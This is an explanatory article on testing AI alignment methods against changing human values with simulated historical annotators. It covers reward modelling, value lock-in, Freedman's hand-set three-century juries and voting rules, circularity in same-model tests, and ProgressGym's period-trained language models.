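# Simulated historical annotators: testing alignment methods on changing values, and how far the results can be trusted

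## Why researchers simulate annotators from the past

Simulated historical annotators are computer programs that judge AI responses in place of people from an earlier period. Researchers use them to test alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend and prefer. Most of these methods fit a system to the preferences people hold at the time of training, but values change, and researchers want to know how well a method works when they do. With a program that judges as someone in 1550 or 1950 might have judged, they can try the method on a second population with different values.

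How useful such a test is depends on how closely the program resembles the people it replaces and on what the researcher wants to conclude.

### Learning from comparisons

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes it fluent, but not yet good at answering people. The best-known remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, a function that scores how much people would prefer a given response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

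The preferences come from annotators, people who read a request and two responses and say which response is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date. The other suggests saying that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. The first is preferred because it fits human values of politeness and professionalism. Ideas about how students should address professors have changed over time, so even this mild example reflects the values of a particular period.

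Annotators also disagree with each other. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind an early model of this kind from OpenAI, the annotators who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A rule for turning choices into scores therefore has to leave room for chance. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score $r$ and makes the probability of preferring A to B depend on the difference between the two scores:

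$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, the probability of picking A is 0.5. If A scores 1 point higher, it is about 0.73, and at 3 points about 0.95. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, because only the gap between them matters. Zeng and colleagues derive the curve from a simple model of choice, in which a person perceives the worth of each response with some random error and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, this model gives exactly the same formula.

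Fitting the reward model reverses this process, inferring scores from choices. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored the chosen response 1 point below. Training lowers the average penalty over many thousands of comparisons, until the scores reproduce the annotators' choices as well as they can.

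Developers can use the finished reward model to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. They can also use it as a filter that picks one of several candidate responses written by the language model. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, filters with a jury of individual reward models that vote. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but many of them keep the Bradley–Terry assumption. Lambert stresses that learning from preferences is now one part of a longer training process that also includes practice on problems with checkable answers. It is used for behavior that has no answer key, where values matter.

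### Value lock-in

The formula has no term for time. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that standard methods assume preferences do not change. These methods weight old and new comparisons equally and treat real changes in preference as noise. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time in one decade and 27% of the time in the next. A reward model fitted to equal amounts of data from both decades will put the probability of preferring A at 50% and the score gap at zero, even though annotators had a preference in each decade. A reward model fitted only to the first decade will keep scoring A a full point above B, however preferences change later.

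Freedman turns this into a thought experiment. Suppose the scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956, for the summer project that gave artificial intelligence its name, had succeeded and had aligned their AI to their own values, and that people had come to use it as widely as they use language models now. People today would find its values repressive, and its continued use would have imposed the moral consensus of 1956 on every decade since. This entrenchment of one period's values, here by AI systems that keep reinforcing them, is called value lock-in. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) raised the same worry about the text that models learn from. For example, English speakers once called a doctor "he" by default, and a model that had learned this habit could keep it in use and make it harder to drop.

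A system may become outdated as people's values change, and it may also influence people so that their values change less than they otherwise would. Fresh data fixes the first problem, and developers who frequently retrain their systems are not in the position of the Dartmouth scientists. Freedman replies that collecting preferences on a large scale and training leading models are both expensive, so developers will be tempted to delay realignment.

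Influence is harder to deal with, and two mathematical models of it reach different conclusions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a society where everyone has a personal assistant. At each step, the assistant's picture of its user's values moves part of the way toward the user's present values, and the user's values move part of the way toward that picture. Because the picture lags behind, the assistant pulls its user's values back toward what they used to be. Users in this model trust an assistant that agrees with them, so trust can stay high while the user's values and the assistant's picture of them both stop matching the conditions around them. The pull is weaker when the assistant updates faster, because its picture lags less.

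In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) instead consider one AI that learns from everybody. It pools people's beliefs about an unknown quantity and reports the result back to them. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, and so counts that opinion twice. The group is certain to miss the truth if the number of people, multiplied by the AI's trust in each person and by each person's trust in the AI, exceeds 1. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. In this setup, stronger learning from people makes the problem worse because it strengthens the feedback loop.

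Neither model shows how large the effect is in real life. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu and colleagues, examined records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. It found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, but rose in other cases. There is stronger evidence that AI can shift opinions. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model changed their views on policy. It is still unclear whether such shifts add up to lock-in across a society.

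### Why simulate, and how

A method meant to handle changing values needs testing on judgments from at least two periods. Researchers cannot collect preferences from the future, and people in earlier centuries left laws, sermons, letters and novels, but no comparisons of chatbot answers. Researchers could collect preferences now and again in thirty years, but they need to choose methods sooner than that.

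Freedman gets around this by using the past as a stand-in for the future. If a method only has to adapt to a population with different values, it doesn't matter whether that population lives later or earlier. Simulation has another advantage when researchers write down the annotators' values themselves. They then know the right answer and can measure how far the method's estimate is from it, which they can't do with real people because the true scores are unknown.

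Researchers build these populations in four main ways:

- They set the weights by hand, deciding for instance how much a sixteenth-century annotator cares about authority or equality, as Freedman does.
- They train language models on the writing of a period and let the models answer, as Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, do for nine centuries.
- They turn survey records, the answers that real people gave to pollsters, into preferences.
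- They take modern preference data and schedule a shift in it, as Son and colleagues do by switching, suddenly or gradually, from one reward model to another as the source of the judgments.

### Three claims a test may support

If a method does well on such a population, the result may support the claim that the method follows changes in values after they happen, that it predicts them, or that it does not itself hold them back, depending on the test. This distinction comes from Qiu and colleagues' *ProgressGym*, which has a separate challenge for each claim. The three claims place very different requirements on the simulated people.

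Testing whether an alignment method can follow changing values requires the least historical accuracy. The cohorts, or groups of simulated annotators assigned to the same period, must differ from each other about as much as real generations do, and in similar respects. The order of the periods hardly matters, and a cohort can be wrong about the details of 1550 and still provide a fair test. But real moral change sometimes introduces a new concept. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) mentions the concept of sexual harassment, which let people recognize and name a wrong they had lacked words for. If simulated generations only put different weights on the same fixed list of concerns, the test is easier than following real moral change.

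A test of prediction needs a simulated population that accurately reproduces which values changed, in what direction, how fast, and ideally why. If a researcher writes a steady rise in concern for equality into the cohorts, a method that extrapolates the rise has only recovered the researcher's view of history, which may be wrong. Knowledge from after the period is a particular danger, because a model meant to simulate annotators from 1700 that has picked up attitudes from 2020 reveals part of what the method is supposed to predict.

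A simulation can show that a method does not hold back change only if the simulated people respond to AI as real people would. This is the most demanding requirement, and the historical record is least useful for meeting it because nobody in the past had an AI to respond to. Researchers have to estimate the strength of AI's influence from other sources, such as experiments on living people, or assume it.

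Researchers disagree about how useful it is for an AI system just to follow people's changing values. Qiu and colleagues argue in *ProgressGym* that following is not enough to prevent lock-in, because a system that mirrors current values still tends to reinforce them. Freedman regards adapting after the fact as a simpler problem that allows more practical solutions. The answer depends on how strongly AI systems affect what people value. If they have little effect, a system that follows well will always catch up. If the effect is strong, the system may keep perfect pace with values whose change it has slowed, and it would still get full marks on a test that measures only following.

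### Drift, noise and progress

These populations undergo value drift, a change over time in the distribution of their values, whether or not the change is for the better. Drift can happen because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people replace them.

People can change their answers without changing their values. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the choices with the same people over three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same case around 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case was hard. Some seemed to have simplified their reasoning, weighing fewer facts about the patients. Others seemed to vary at random, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive.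 An alignment method should respond to considered changes of mind and ignore those caused by fatigue, but researchers can't tell them apart from a record of choices alone. Many simulations avoid this form of the problem because the researcher decides in advance which changes are real.

Moral progress is a change in moral beliefs or practices that is an improvement. Judging whether a change is an improvement requires a standard independent of the change, and philosophers disagree about which standard to use. Sauer and colleagues describe a broad view, which counts any morally desirable change as progress, and several narrower ones. On one narrower view, a tyrant's death from cancer is welcome but isn't progress, because no one's moral capacities brought it about. Some philosophers measure progress by a single standard, such as total happiness, while others, including Sauer and colleagues,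 prefer several. Many writers avoid choosing a standard by starting from cases that nearly everyone accepts as progress, such as the abolition of slavery. Critics object that this approach assumes present-day moral views.

Researchers also can't assume that later values are better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes an emerging consensus among philosophers that progress is possible but local, open-ended and far from linear. A test that scores a method by how close it comes to the values of a later century therefore measures progress only where the later values were better.

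### Two questions of validity

Researchers who study measurement have names for the two questions that hang over all of this work. Construct validity is the question of whether a study measures what it claims to measure. External validity is the question of to whom, and where, its findings generalize. (Both definitions follow *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).)

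A simulated sixteenth-century annotator has construct validity if it judges like a person of that century rather than a modern caricature of one. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists kinds of evidence for validity that readily apply here. One is coverage, meaning that the test questions should span the moral concerns of the period, beyond the few topics on which a modern reader expects the past to look strange. Another is agreement with an outside criterion, such as what people of the time wrote or enacted. A third is the pattern of relations between measures. For example, a cohort that defers to authority on questions about kings should also do so on questions about fathers, but it should not sound old-fashioned about everything.

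A test can have construct validity without external validity. For example, a dataset whose preferences switch on a known date measures whether a method notices a switch, as intended. But real people's values may never change that way, in which case the method may do worse with them.

Researchers can check a simulation of living people by asking the people and the simulation the same questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews such checks, including one that compared language models with human survey answers about emotions and attitudes that vary over time. The correlations in that comparison ranged widely. For most of the past, researchers have no such survey to compare with.

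## Setting the values by hand: juries from three centuries

The most direct way to simulate a historical annotator is to decide what that person cared about and write it down as numbers. Freedman does this for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries to demonstrate adaptive pluralistic alignment, a method for keeping an AI system aligned with a population whose members disagree and whose values change.

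In this method, developers first find a small set of dimensions on which people's preferences differ, and describe each person by weights on those dimensions. The weights give each person a reward model, and a jury of these models votes on what the AI system should answer. Years later, developers collect a few comparisons from new people, fit weights for them and add them to the pool of jurors, without changing the dimensions.

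### Shared dimensions, individual weights

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score for everybody. A separate reward model for each person would respect their differences, but few people would sit through the comparisons needed to train it. Freedman adopts a compromise that Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) proposed in *LoRe*. Every response $x$ gets $K$ scores, one per dimension, and these are the same for everybody. Person $n$ then combines them in a weighted sum:

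$$r_n(x) = w_{n1}\,\phi_1(x) + \dots + w_{nK}\,\phi_K(x)$$

Here $\phi_k(x)$ is the response's score on dimension $k$, and $w_{nk}$ is how much the person cares about that dimension. Suppose there are only two dimensions, and a response scores 2 on brevity and −1 on warmth. Someone with weights of 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth gives it a total of 1.4, while someone with the weights reversed gives it −0.4. The totals then go into the Bradley–Terry formula as usual.

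Developers don't know the dimensions or the weights in advance. A program adjusts both together until the predicted choices match those of a large group of annotators as closely as possible. The resulting dimensions have no names, and it may be hard to say what they stand for. But once the dimensions are learned, describing a new person takes only $K$ numbers. In an earlier version of the paper, written for a 2026 workshop, Freedman used eight dimensions learned from 1,029 participants in PRISM, a dataset of preferences that people from 75 countries expressed about language models' responses.

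### A jury that votes

To answer a question, a language model writes several candidate responses. Each juror is one person's reward model. It ranks the candidates by score, and a voting rule picks a winner from all the jurors' rankings. Training a single reward model on everybody's comparisons also combines their preferences, but without showing how. With a jury, an auditor can see how each juror ranked the candidates, and an operator can change which jurors are included or how their votes count.

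Freedman also expects a jury to be harder to game, since a response that exploits a flaw in one reward model must still score well with the others. But this protection is incomplete because all the jurors share the same dimensions, so a flaw in scoring one dimension affects every juror that gives it weight.

Freedman compares four voting rules. Plurality elects the response with the most first-place votes. Borda count gives each response points for its place in each juror's ranking and elects the one with the most points. Instant runoff removes the response with the fewest first-place votes, passes those votes to each juror's next choice, and repeats. Copeland's method elects the response that wins the most head-to-head majority contests.

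An invented jury of 30 shows how much the rule can matter. Say the candidates are a traditional response, a compromise and a progressive one:

- 12 jurors rank them traditional, compromise, progressive.
- 10 rank them progressive, compromise, traditional.
- 8 rank them compromise, progressive, traditional.

The same 30 rankings produce three different winners, depending on the voting rule. The traditional response wins under plurality, with 12 first places. Instant runoff eliminates the compromise and transfers its eight votes to the progressive response, which wins 18 to 12. Under Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, the compromise wins with 38 points, against 28 for the progressive response and 24 for the traditional one. The compromise also wins under Copeland's method, beating the traditional response 18 to 12 and the progressive one 20 to 10.

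Freedman favors instant runoff because language models tend to write several versions of the same answer. Suppose the traditional response comes in three wordings, each with four first-place votes. The progressive response now wins under plurality with ten votes, although nobody has changed their mind. Instant runoff gives the same result as before, because the votes for each wording it removes move to the next wording.

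### Jurors from a later time

When values have shifted, developers ask new participants a small selection of the original questions. They then fit weights for these people over the old dimensions, which is far easier than learning new ones, and the participants can serve on later juries. Freedman also derives a bound on how far such a jury can fall behind a changing population.

The saving depends on old dimensions being able to express new values. The dimensions capture whatever the first group of annotators disagreed about. If almost everyone in that group took some practice for granted, the fitted dimensions would probably not separate responses that defend the practice from responses that condemn it. A later generation that rejected the practice could then answer every question honestly and still get weights that don't reflect its objection. The choice of questions matters for the same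 reason. In the workshop version, Freedman picked topics on which values were expected to vary across centuries, such as gender roles and religion, partly with a language model and partly by hand. This approach works when the researcher already knows which values changed.

### Writing down three centuries

For the hand-made cohorts, Freedman replaces the learned dimensions with six named ones, the moral foundations measured by the MFQ-2 questionnaire. Care means avoiding harm to others, equality means equal treatment and outcomes, and proportionality means rewards that match merit or contribution. Loyalty means cooperating with one's own group and competing with outsiders, authority means deference to legitimate authorities and tradition, and purity means avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination. Freedman notes that researchers have validated these dimensions across populations but not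 across time. Because the dimensions are set by hand, the demonstration skips the learning in the first stage and tests only the voting and the fitting of new weights.

Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote all 78 short responses used as material. Of these, 48 answer six calibration questions, such as whether the law should punish blasphemy or whether a married couple may divorce. The simulated annotators compare these responses, and their weights are fitted to the comparisons. The other 30 answer the three demonstration questions on which the juries vote: whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men, whether marriage should be a lifelong union of a man and a woman with the husband as head, and whether the state should try and punish people accused of witchcraft.

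Two fresh instances of the same model then rated every response on every foundation, from −2 (strongly goes against it) to +2 (strongly upholds it). The average of the two ratings serves as the response's score on that dimension. These are the scores for the ten responses on women's rights:

| No. | Position | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
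| 1 | Same rights; old customs were unjust | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | The same position in other words | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Same rights, without conditions | 2 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | No; Scripture makes the husband head | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | No; God gave the sexes different stations | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | No; Heaven set the man over the woman | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
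| 7 | No; power should follow taxes and military service | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | Women's war work has earned them the vote | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | Women need protection, not identical rights | 1.5 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | A people under foreign rule needs its women's votes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An annotator consists of six weights, which may be negative. Each century's cohort is a mixture of two types, for example traditionalists and progressives, and Freedman chose each type's average weights by hand. To create an annotator, a program picks a type with probability equal to its share of the cohort, then adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each of that type's average weights. The averages follow a broad claim that people in earlier periods gave more weight to loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality, and less to equality. Freedman says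 they are not estimates from historical data. Using two types means that a century's annotators don't all share one opinion, but it also limits their diversity to two clusters.

Each annotator compares 20 randomly drawn pairs of calibration responses. The choices are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so an annotator sometimes picks the response that scores lower by their own weights. A fitting program then estimates the six weights using only the 20 choices.

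Twenty choices provide little information about an annotator's weights. Only 83 of the 168 possible pairs differ on equality, so about half of a typical annotator's answers carry direct information about the equality weight. Some set of weights may also fit an annotator's choices perfectly. The program could then keep improving the fit by making the weights larger without limit. Freedman prevents this with regularization, an added penalty that grows with the squared size of the weights.

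The recovered weights rank responses much as the true weights do. Agreement between the two rankings is 0.91 for the 16th century, 0.86 for the 20th and 0.90 for the 21st, where 1 means identical rankings. Rankings are the right thing to compare because the voting rules use only them, so doubling all of a juror's weights changes no vote.

### One vote by hand

Take the average 16th-century traditionalist and response 6 on women's rights, the one that sets man over woman as Christ is over the Church. From the table, its total is:

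$$-2\,w_{\text{equality}} + w_{\text{proportionality}} + w_{\text{loyalty}} + 2\,w_{\text{authority}} + w_{\text{purity}}$$

With the traditionalist's weights, response 6 scores 7.2. Response 1, which demands equal voting and property rights for women, scores the care weight plus twice the equality weight minus the authority weight, or −2.7. The traditionalist therefore prefers response 6 to response 1 by 9.9 points. The average 21st-century progressive gives response 3 a score of 5.1 and response 6 a score of −3.6, preferring response 3 by 8.7 points.

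Individual variation hardly matters when the margins are this large. The scores of responses 6 and 1 differ by −1, −4, 1, 1, 3 and 1 on the six foundations, so random variation of 0.3 in each weight moves the traditionalist's margin by a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{29}$, or about 1.6 points. A traditionalist who truly preferred response 1 would have to be more than six standard deviations from the average, which would happen about once in two billion draws. A 21st-century progressive would truly prefer response 6 to response 3 about once in 400,000 draws. These figures quantify Freedman's own caveat that the winner in a homogeneous cohort largely follows by construction.

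Small differences in the ratings determine the rest. Freedman asked for responses 4, 5 and 6 to be three wordings of one position, so that the slate would contain near-duplicates. The raters gave response 6 one point for loyalty and the other two none. Every juror with a positive weight on loyalty therefore ranks 6 above 4 and 5, and every juror scores 4 and 5 the same.

### What the juries chose

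Each jury has 30 members, either all from one century or ten from each. Freedman drew every jury 200 times, with new annotators and newly fitted weights each time. Single-century juries from each of the three centuries voted on three questions, and all four voting rules picked the same response in seven of the nine votes. For the mixed juries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. Three questions are too few to show how often this happens in general, but the pattern is what one would expect from voting theory, since any reasonable rule picks a favorite that most jurors share, while the choice of rule helps decide whose preferences prevail among divided jurors.

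The vote on witchcraft shows a limit of the design. Under all four rules, the 20th-century jury chose response 3, which calls prosecution the magistrate's plain duty, although European courts had all but stopped trying people for witchcraft before 1800. The ratings help explain why. Responses 1, 2 and 3 all demand prosecution in nearly the same terms. Response 3 has the same ratings as response 1 except for half a point more on authority, and the same ratings as response 2 except for half a point more on care. It also has the highest possible score on purity, so it appeals to any juror who gives purity, authority and loyalty a fair amount of weight.

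Many people in 1950 did give them weight but had no wish to try witches, because they did not believe witches existed. Six moral weights can represent how much someone minds defilement but not what that person believes to be true, so a change in factual belief can appear in the simulation only as a change in values, if it appears at all.

The workshop version of the paper instead used language models further trained on texts from the 16th and 20th centuries as its historical annotators. These models compared candidate responses while playing invented people, such as a Russian Orthodox monk, and real PRISM participants represented the present. At first, the only candidate responses were "yes" and "no". Both historical juries rejected equal rights for women, gave husbands the final say over money, and supported trying accused witches. The present-day jury took the opposite side each time. The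 mixed jury, in which historical annotators held two-thirds of the seats, sided with the historical juries.

The pattern did not hold with ten longer responses on women's rights. The 20th-century jury had said "no" to the short question, but under all four rules it now chose a response that begins "Yes" and goes on to call the framing of rights too narrow. The present-day jury had said "yes", but under two of the four rules it chose a response about "distinct natural roles ordained by God and nature". Agreement among jurors was weak in every group. The average correlation between two jurors' rankings was 0.05 for the 16th century, 0.26 for the 20th and −0.09 for the present, where 0 means no relation. With ten jurors who barely agree, the winner may be close to accidental, though Freedman reads the variety of winners from the present-day jury as a sign of realistic diversity. The fitted weights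 of the historical jurors had also mostly collapsed onto a single dimension each, which Freedman takes as a sign that the simulated preferences lacked diversity.

Hand-set weights avoid this confusion because the researcher knows what each juror is supposed to value and can check the vote against it. But the researcher can no longer learn anything about the past from this check.

### When the same model makes and fits the data

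Freedman's annotators weigh six foundations and choose with Bradley–Terry noise, and the fitting program assumes the same foundations and the same kind and amount of noise. Mathematicians who reconstruct hidden objects from indirect measurements, such as the shape of a body from the waves it scatters, call this an "inverse crime". *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) defines it as using the same, or very nearly the same, theoretical ingredients to produce artificial data and to work back from them. According to the textbook in which the phrase first appeared, the result of doing this is trivial.

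A calculation adapted from Wirgin shows how such a test can hide an error. Suppose a quantity $p$ produces a measurement $d = p + 0.5p^2$, but the analyst believes that $d = p$. If the true value is 0.4, the measurement is 0.48, and the analyst's estimate is 20% too high. If the analyst tests the procedure on artificial data made with the wrong formula, a value of 0.4 produces a measurement of 0.4, and the procedure recovers it perfectly because it assumes the same wrong formula.

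Wirgin thinks testing a method on data made with the same model has a worse reputation than it deserves, since it can expose problems that would exist even if the theory were right. In one of his examples, calculating a mirror's position from a reflected wave gives infinitely many answers, even with the correct theory. Measuring at a second frequency removes the ambiguity. Preference data can have the same problem. If no pair of calibration responses differed on loyalty, no number of comparisons would reveal an annotator's loyalty weight, and a same-model test would show this at once. In medical imaging with electric currents, *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* treats recovery with the same model as a natural first check, whose failure points to a fault in the program. Best practice after that is to make the data with an independent model.

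Psychologists use the same kind of check and call it parameter recovery. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* describes the usual steps: fit a model to real people's answers, simulate new answers from the fitted values, fit the model again, and compare the two sets of values. It likens the result to internal consistency, which is how well a questionnaire's items agree with each other. Freedman's version starts from invented values, so no step involves real answers. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior*, which concerns brain recordings, recommends the check for every new model but notes that it establishes self-consistency whether or not the model reflects reality.

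The agreement figures of 0.91, 0.86 and 0.90 belong in this category. They show that a regularized fit to 20 noisy choices recovers a juror's ranking with little loss when the assumptions about the juror are correct. The demonstration uses different questions from the calibration, so the fitted weights have to carry over to responses the annotator has never compared. Together with the votes, these results show that the pipeline runs from start to finish, that changing a jury's members changes its answer, and that changing the voting rule can too. Freedman claims no more than this, and describes the work as a proof of concept and the simulated annotators as a coarse proxy for people of the past.

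Results for the method behind the first stage suggest how far performance can fall when real people replace simulated ones. Bose and colleagues tested it on simulated users whose preferences were weighted sums of ten existing reward models, the structure the method assumes. After nine comparisons from a new user, it predicted 93–96% of that user's other choices. With real annotators comparing summaries of Reddit posts, it predicted 66–67%, even after 50 comparisons from each annotator. On PRISM it reached 71%. The matching structure only partly explains the gap. The simulated users also compared their highest-scoring response with their lowest-scoring one and never made mistakes, whereas people often have to choose between similar responses and sometimes contradict themselves. The method beat a single shared reward model in all of these tests, by about ten percentage points on PRISM.

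The ratings introduce a second circularity into Freedman's design, because the same model wrote the responses and rated them. The two raters are separate instances of that model, and neither saw the other's scores or the profiles used to write the responses. Their scores have a correlation of 0.97 and match exactly 93% of the time. But if the model misrepresents what purity meant to a 16th-century preacher, the mistake will appear in the response and both raters will score it as purity. The high correlation shows that the ratings are consistent, and independent ratings by historians could show whether they are accurate.

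The ratings also leave out much of what a response says. Freedman specified each demonstration response by six target numbers and kept a short description of the intended position, but gave the model only the numbers. For response 10, on women's rights, the description was communitarian skepticism about talk of rights. The model was given numbers that specified strong loyalty and some care and authority, and it wrote a nationalist argument for giving women the vote. For response 8, the description was civil but not political rights, and the model wrote an argument for extending the vote. The targets and the ratings of the 30 responses still have a correlation of 0.94. Opposite answers to a question can evidently have similar moral profiles, and a juror who scores only the profile will find them about equally good.

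### Harder versions of the test

A stricter simulation would generate the annotators with one model and fit them with a different one. Researchers who reconstruct the shapes of asteroids from their varying brightness give similar advice. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) warns that using the same model for both steps leads to overconfident results. It adds that using a finer grid for the artificial data is not enough, and that the noise and physical assumptions should differ too.

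The most informative change to Freedman's cohorts would be to give the annotators a concern that the fitting program leaves out. For example, the annotators could still care about purity while the program uses only the other five foundations. On witchcraft, response 3 condemns the witch mainly as a source of defilement, while response 10 condemns her as a traitor to the king. Response 10 scores higher on loyalty and authority, so the program would tend to predict that traditional jurors prefer it, even those who prefer response 3 because of purity. A researcher could count how many votes change and check whether the jury's decision changes too.

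*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a test. Its simulated users like or dislike each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The method is not given the properties and has to learn its own dimensions from other users' choices. After ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted about 70% of choices correctly. When the dimensions were instead learned from pooled data that did not distinguish between users, fitting individual weights did no better than using none. So a few weights per person are useful only if the dimensions capture what people disagree about. The third stage of Freedman's pipeline fits new weights for a new generation but keeps the old dimensions, which may miss what that generation disagrees about. The test still favors the method in one respect, because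 the simulated users add up their likes and dislikes as the method assumes.

The noise rule deserves the same treatment. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator almost never makes a mistake when the gap in scores is large. With a gap of 9.9 points, as between responses 6 and 1 for the average traditionalist, the chance of a mistake is about one in 20,000. Living people are less reliable, as the changed answers in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues suggest. If a tired annotator clicks on the wrong response in such a pair, the click counts as strong evidence about values, and the fitting program changes the weights to fit it. A simulation could include some careless answers that don't depend on the scores.

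Work on robots that infer people's goals from their behavior suggests that a wrong rule can do damage. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared fits that used the correct model of a person's irrationality with fits that always assumed standard noise (the Bradley–Terry rule is one case). The wrong assumption hurt far more than the irrationality did. For example, when a short-sighted person walks toward the only reward in view, the robot concludes that the reward farther away can't be worth much more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), an earlier paper by Freedman and co-authors, examines robots that are wrong about which options a person could have chosen. In the most extreme case, the robot moves toward the opposite of the person's true preferences.

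Even small errors in the model of the person can matter. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases in behavior, if an adversary designs them, can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred values. They also identify reasonable conditions under which the error in the values grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Whether simulated historical annotators would meet those conditions is an open question. Freedman's model cannot represent a person with an absolute rule. In a weighted sum, enough compassion can always make up for some sacrilege, but a devout annotator might reject any response that excuses blasphemy, whatever else it says. A cohort of such annotators would violate both the weighted sum and the noise rule.

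Fewer comparisons would make the test harder without changing the model. Freedman cites Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) for the claim that ten comparisons are enough to find a person's weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* mostly uses evidence from language models playing users. The researchers also recruited 28 volunteers, learned each one's weights from 15 comparisons, and tested personalized responses against ordinary ones from GPT-4o. The volunteers preferred the personalized response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This encouraging result shows that the weights were useful for tailoring responses, but not how close they were to the volunteers' true weights.

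*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) accounts better for the remaining uncertainty by calculating a range of plausible weights from a person's choices, rather than a single best set. The ranges contained the true weights about as often as they should, but the simulations that showed this again used the method's own model to generate the data.

Each juror in Freedman's juries ranks the candidates by a single estimate of its weights, with no such range. With fewer comparisons, regularization pulls the weights closer to zero and the candidates' scores closer together, but the juror still submits a full ranking. The voting rules count all rankings equally, so a juror fitted to three comparisons has as much influence as one fitted to three hundred. A simulation that varied the number of comparisons per juror could show how often jurors with few comparisons decide the outcome.

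## Training models on the writing of a period

Hand-set weights reflect only what the researcher already believed about the past. A language model can instead learn a period's attitudes from what people wrote at the time. To build such a period-trained model, researchers can train a modern model further on old text, which takes fairly little compute but leaves the effects of its earlier training in place. Or they can train a model from scratch on old text alone, which excludes modern influences much better but requires more text than survives from some centuries.

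Telling a modern model to write as if it were 1913 would be simpler still, but this did not work well with GPT-4o. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) gave the model passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A program that estimates when a text was published was then run on both the real passages and the continuations. Its estimates peaked in the early 20th century for the real passages and in the 21st for GPT-4o's continuations. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples of period prose instead of one did not help.

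Newer models imitate style far better. According to *Chronologic* (2026), when a user tells GPT-6 to write something from 1884, an automated judge usually dates the result to within four years of that date. The remaining fault is that these models exaggerate whatever in old prose departs from present-day norms. Female characters, for example, may become excessively pious. This is a serious fault in an annotator because it distorts the differences in values that a test needs to get right.

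### Further training on nine centuries

ProgressGym, which Qiu and colleagues released in 2024, has a model for each century from the 13th to the 21st. Its 38 GB of text dates from 1221 to 2022 and comes from the Internet Archive, Project Gutenberg, Early English Books Online and the Pile of Law, a collection of legal documents. The Pile of Law makes up more than two-thirds of the characters, and nearly all of the text is in English.

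For each century, the researchers continued training two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's text, which produced 18 models. The two sizes have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To make the models answer questions, the researchers then trained each one on about 3,000 questions with answers, which GPT-4 had picked from three modern collections. GPT-4 kept only exchanges that it judged to be "timeless", meaning they could have happened at any point in the past millennium, and "value-neutral", meaning they could have come from a person with any belief system.

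Temporal leakage is the intrusion of later knowledge or attitudes into a model of the past. It can happen at several points in ProgressGym, beginning with Llama 3, which was trained on modern text before it was trained on any of the historical collection. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that such models keep their later knowledge, and that no prompt can fully remove its influence. They compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed.

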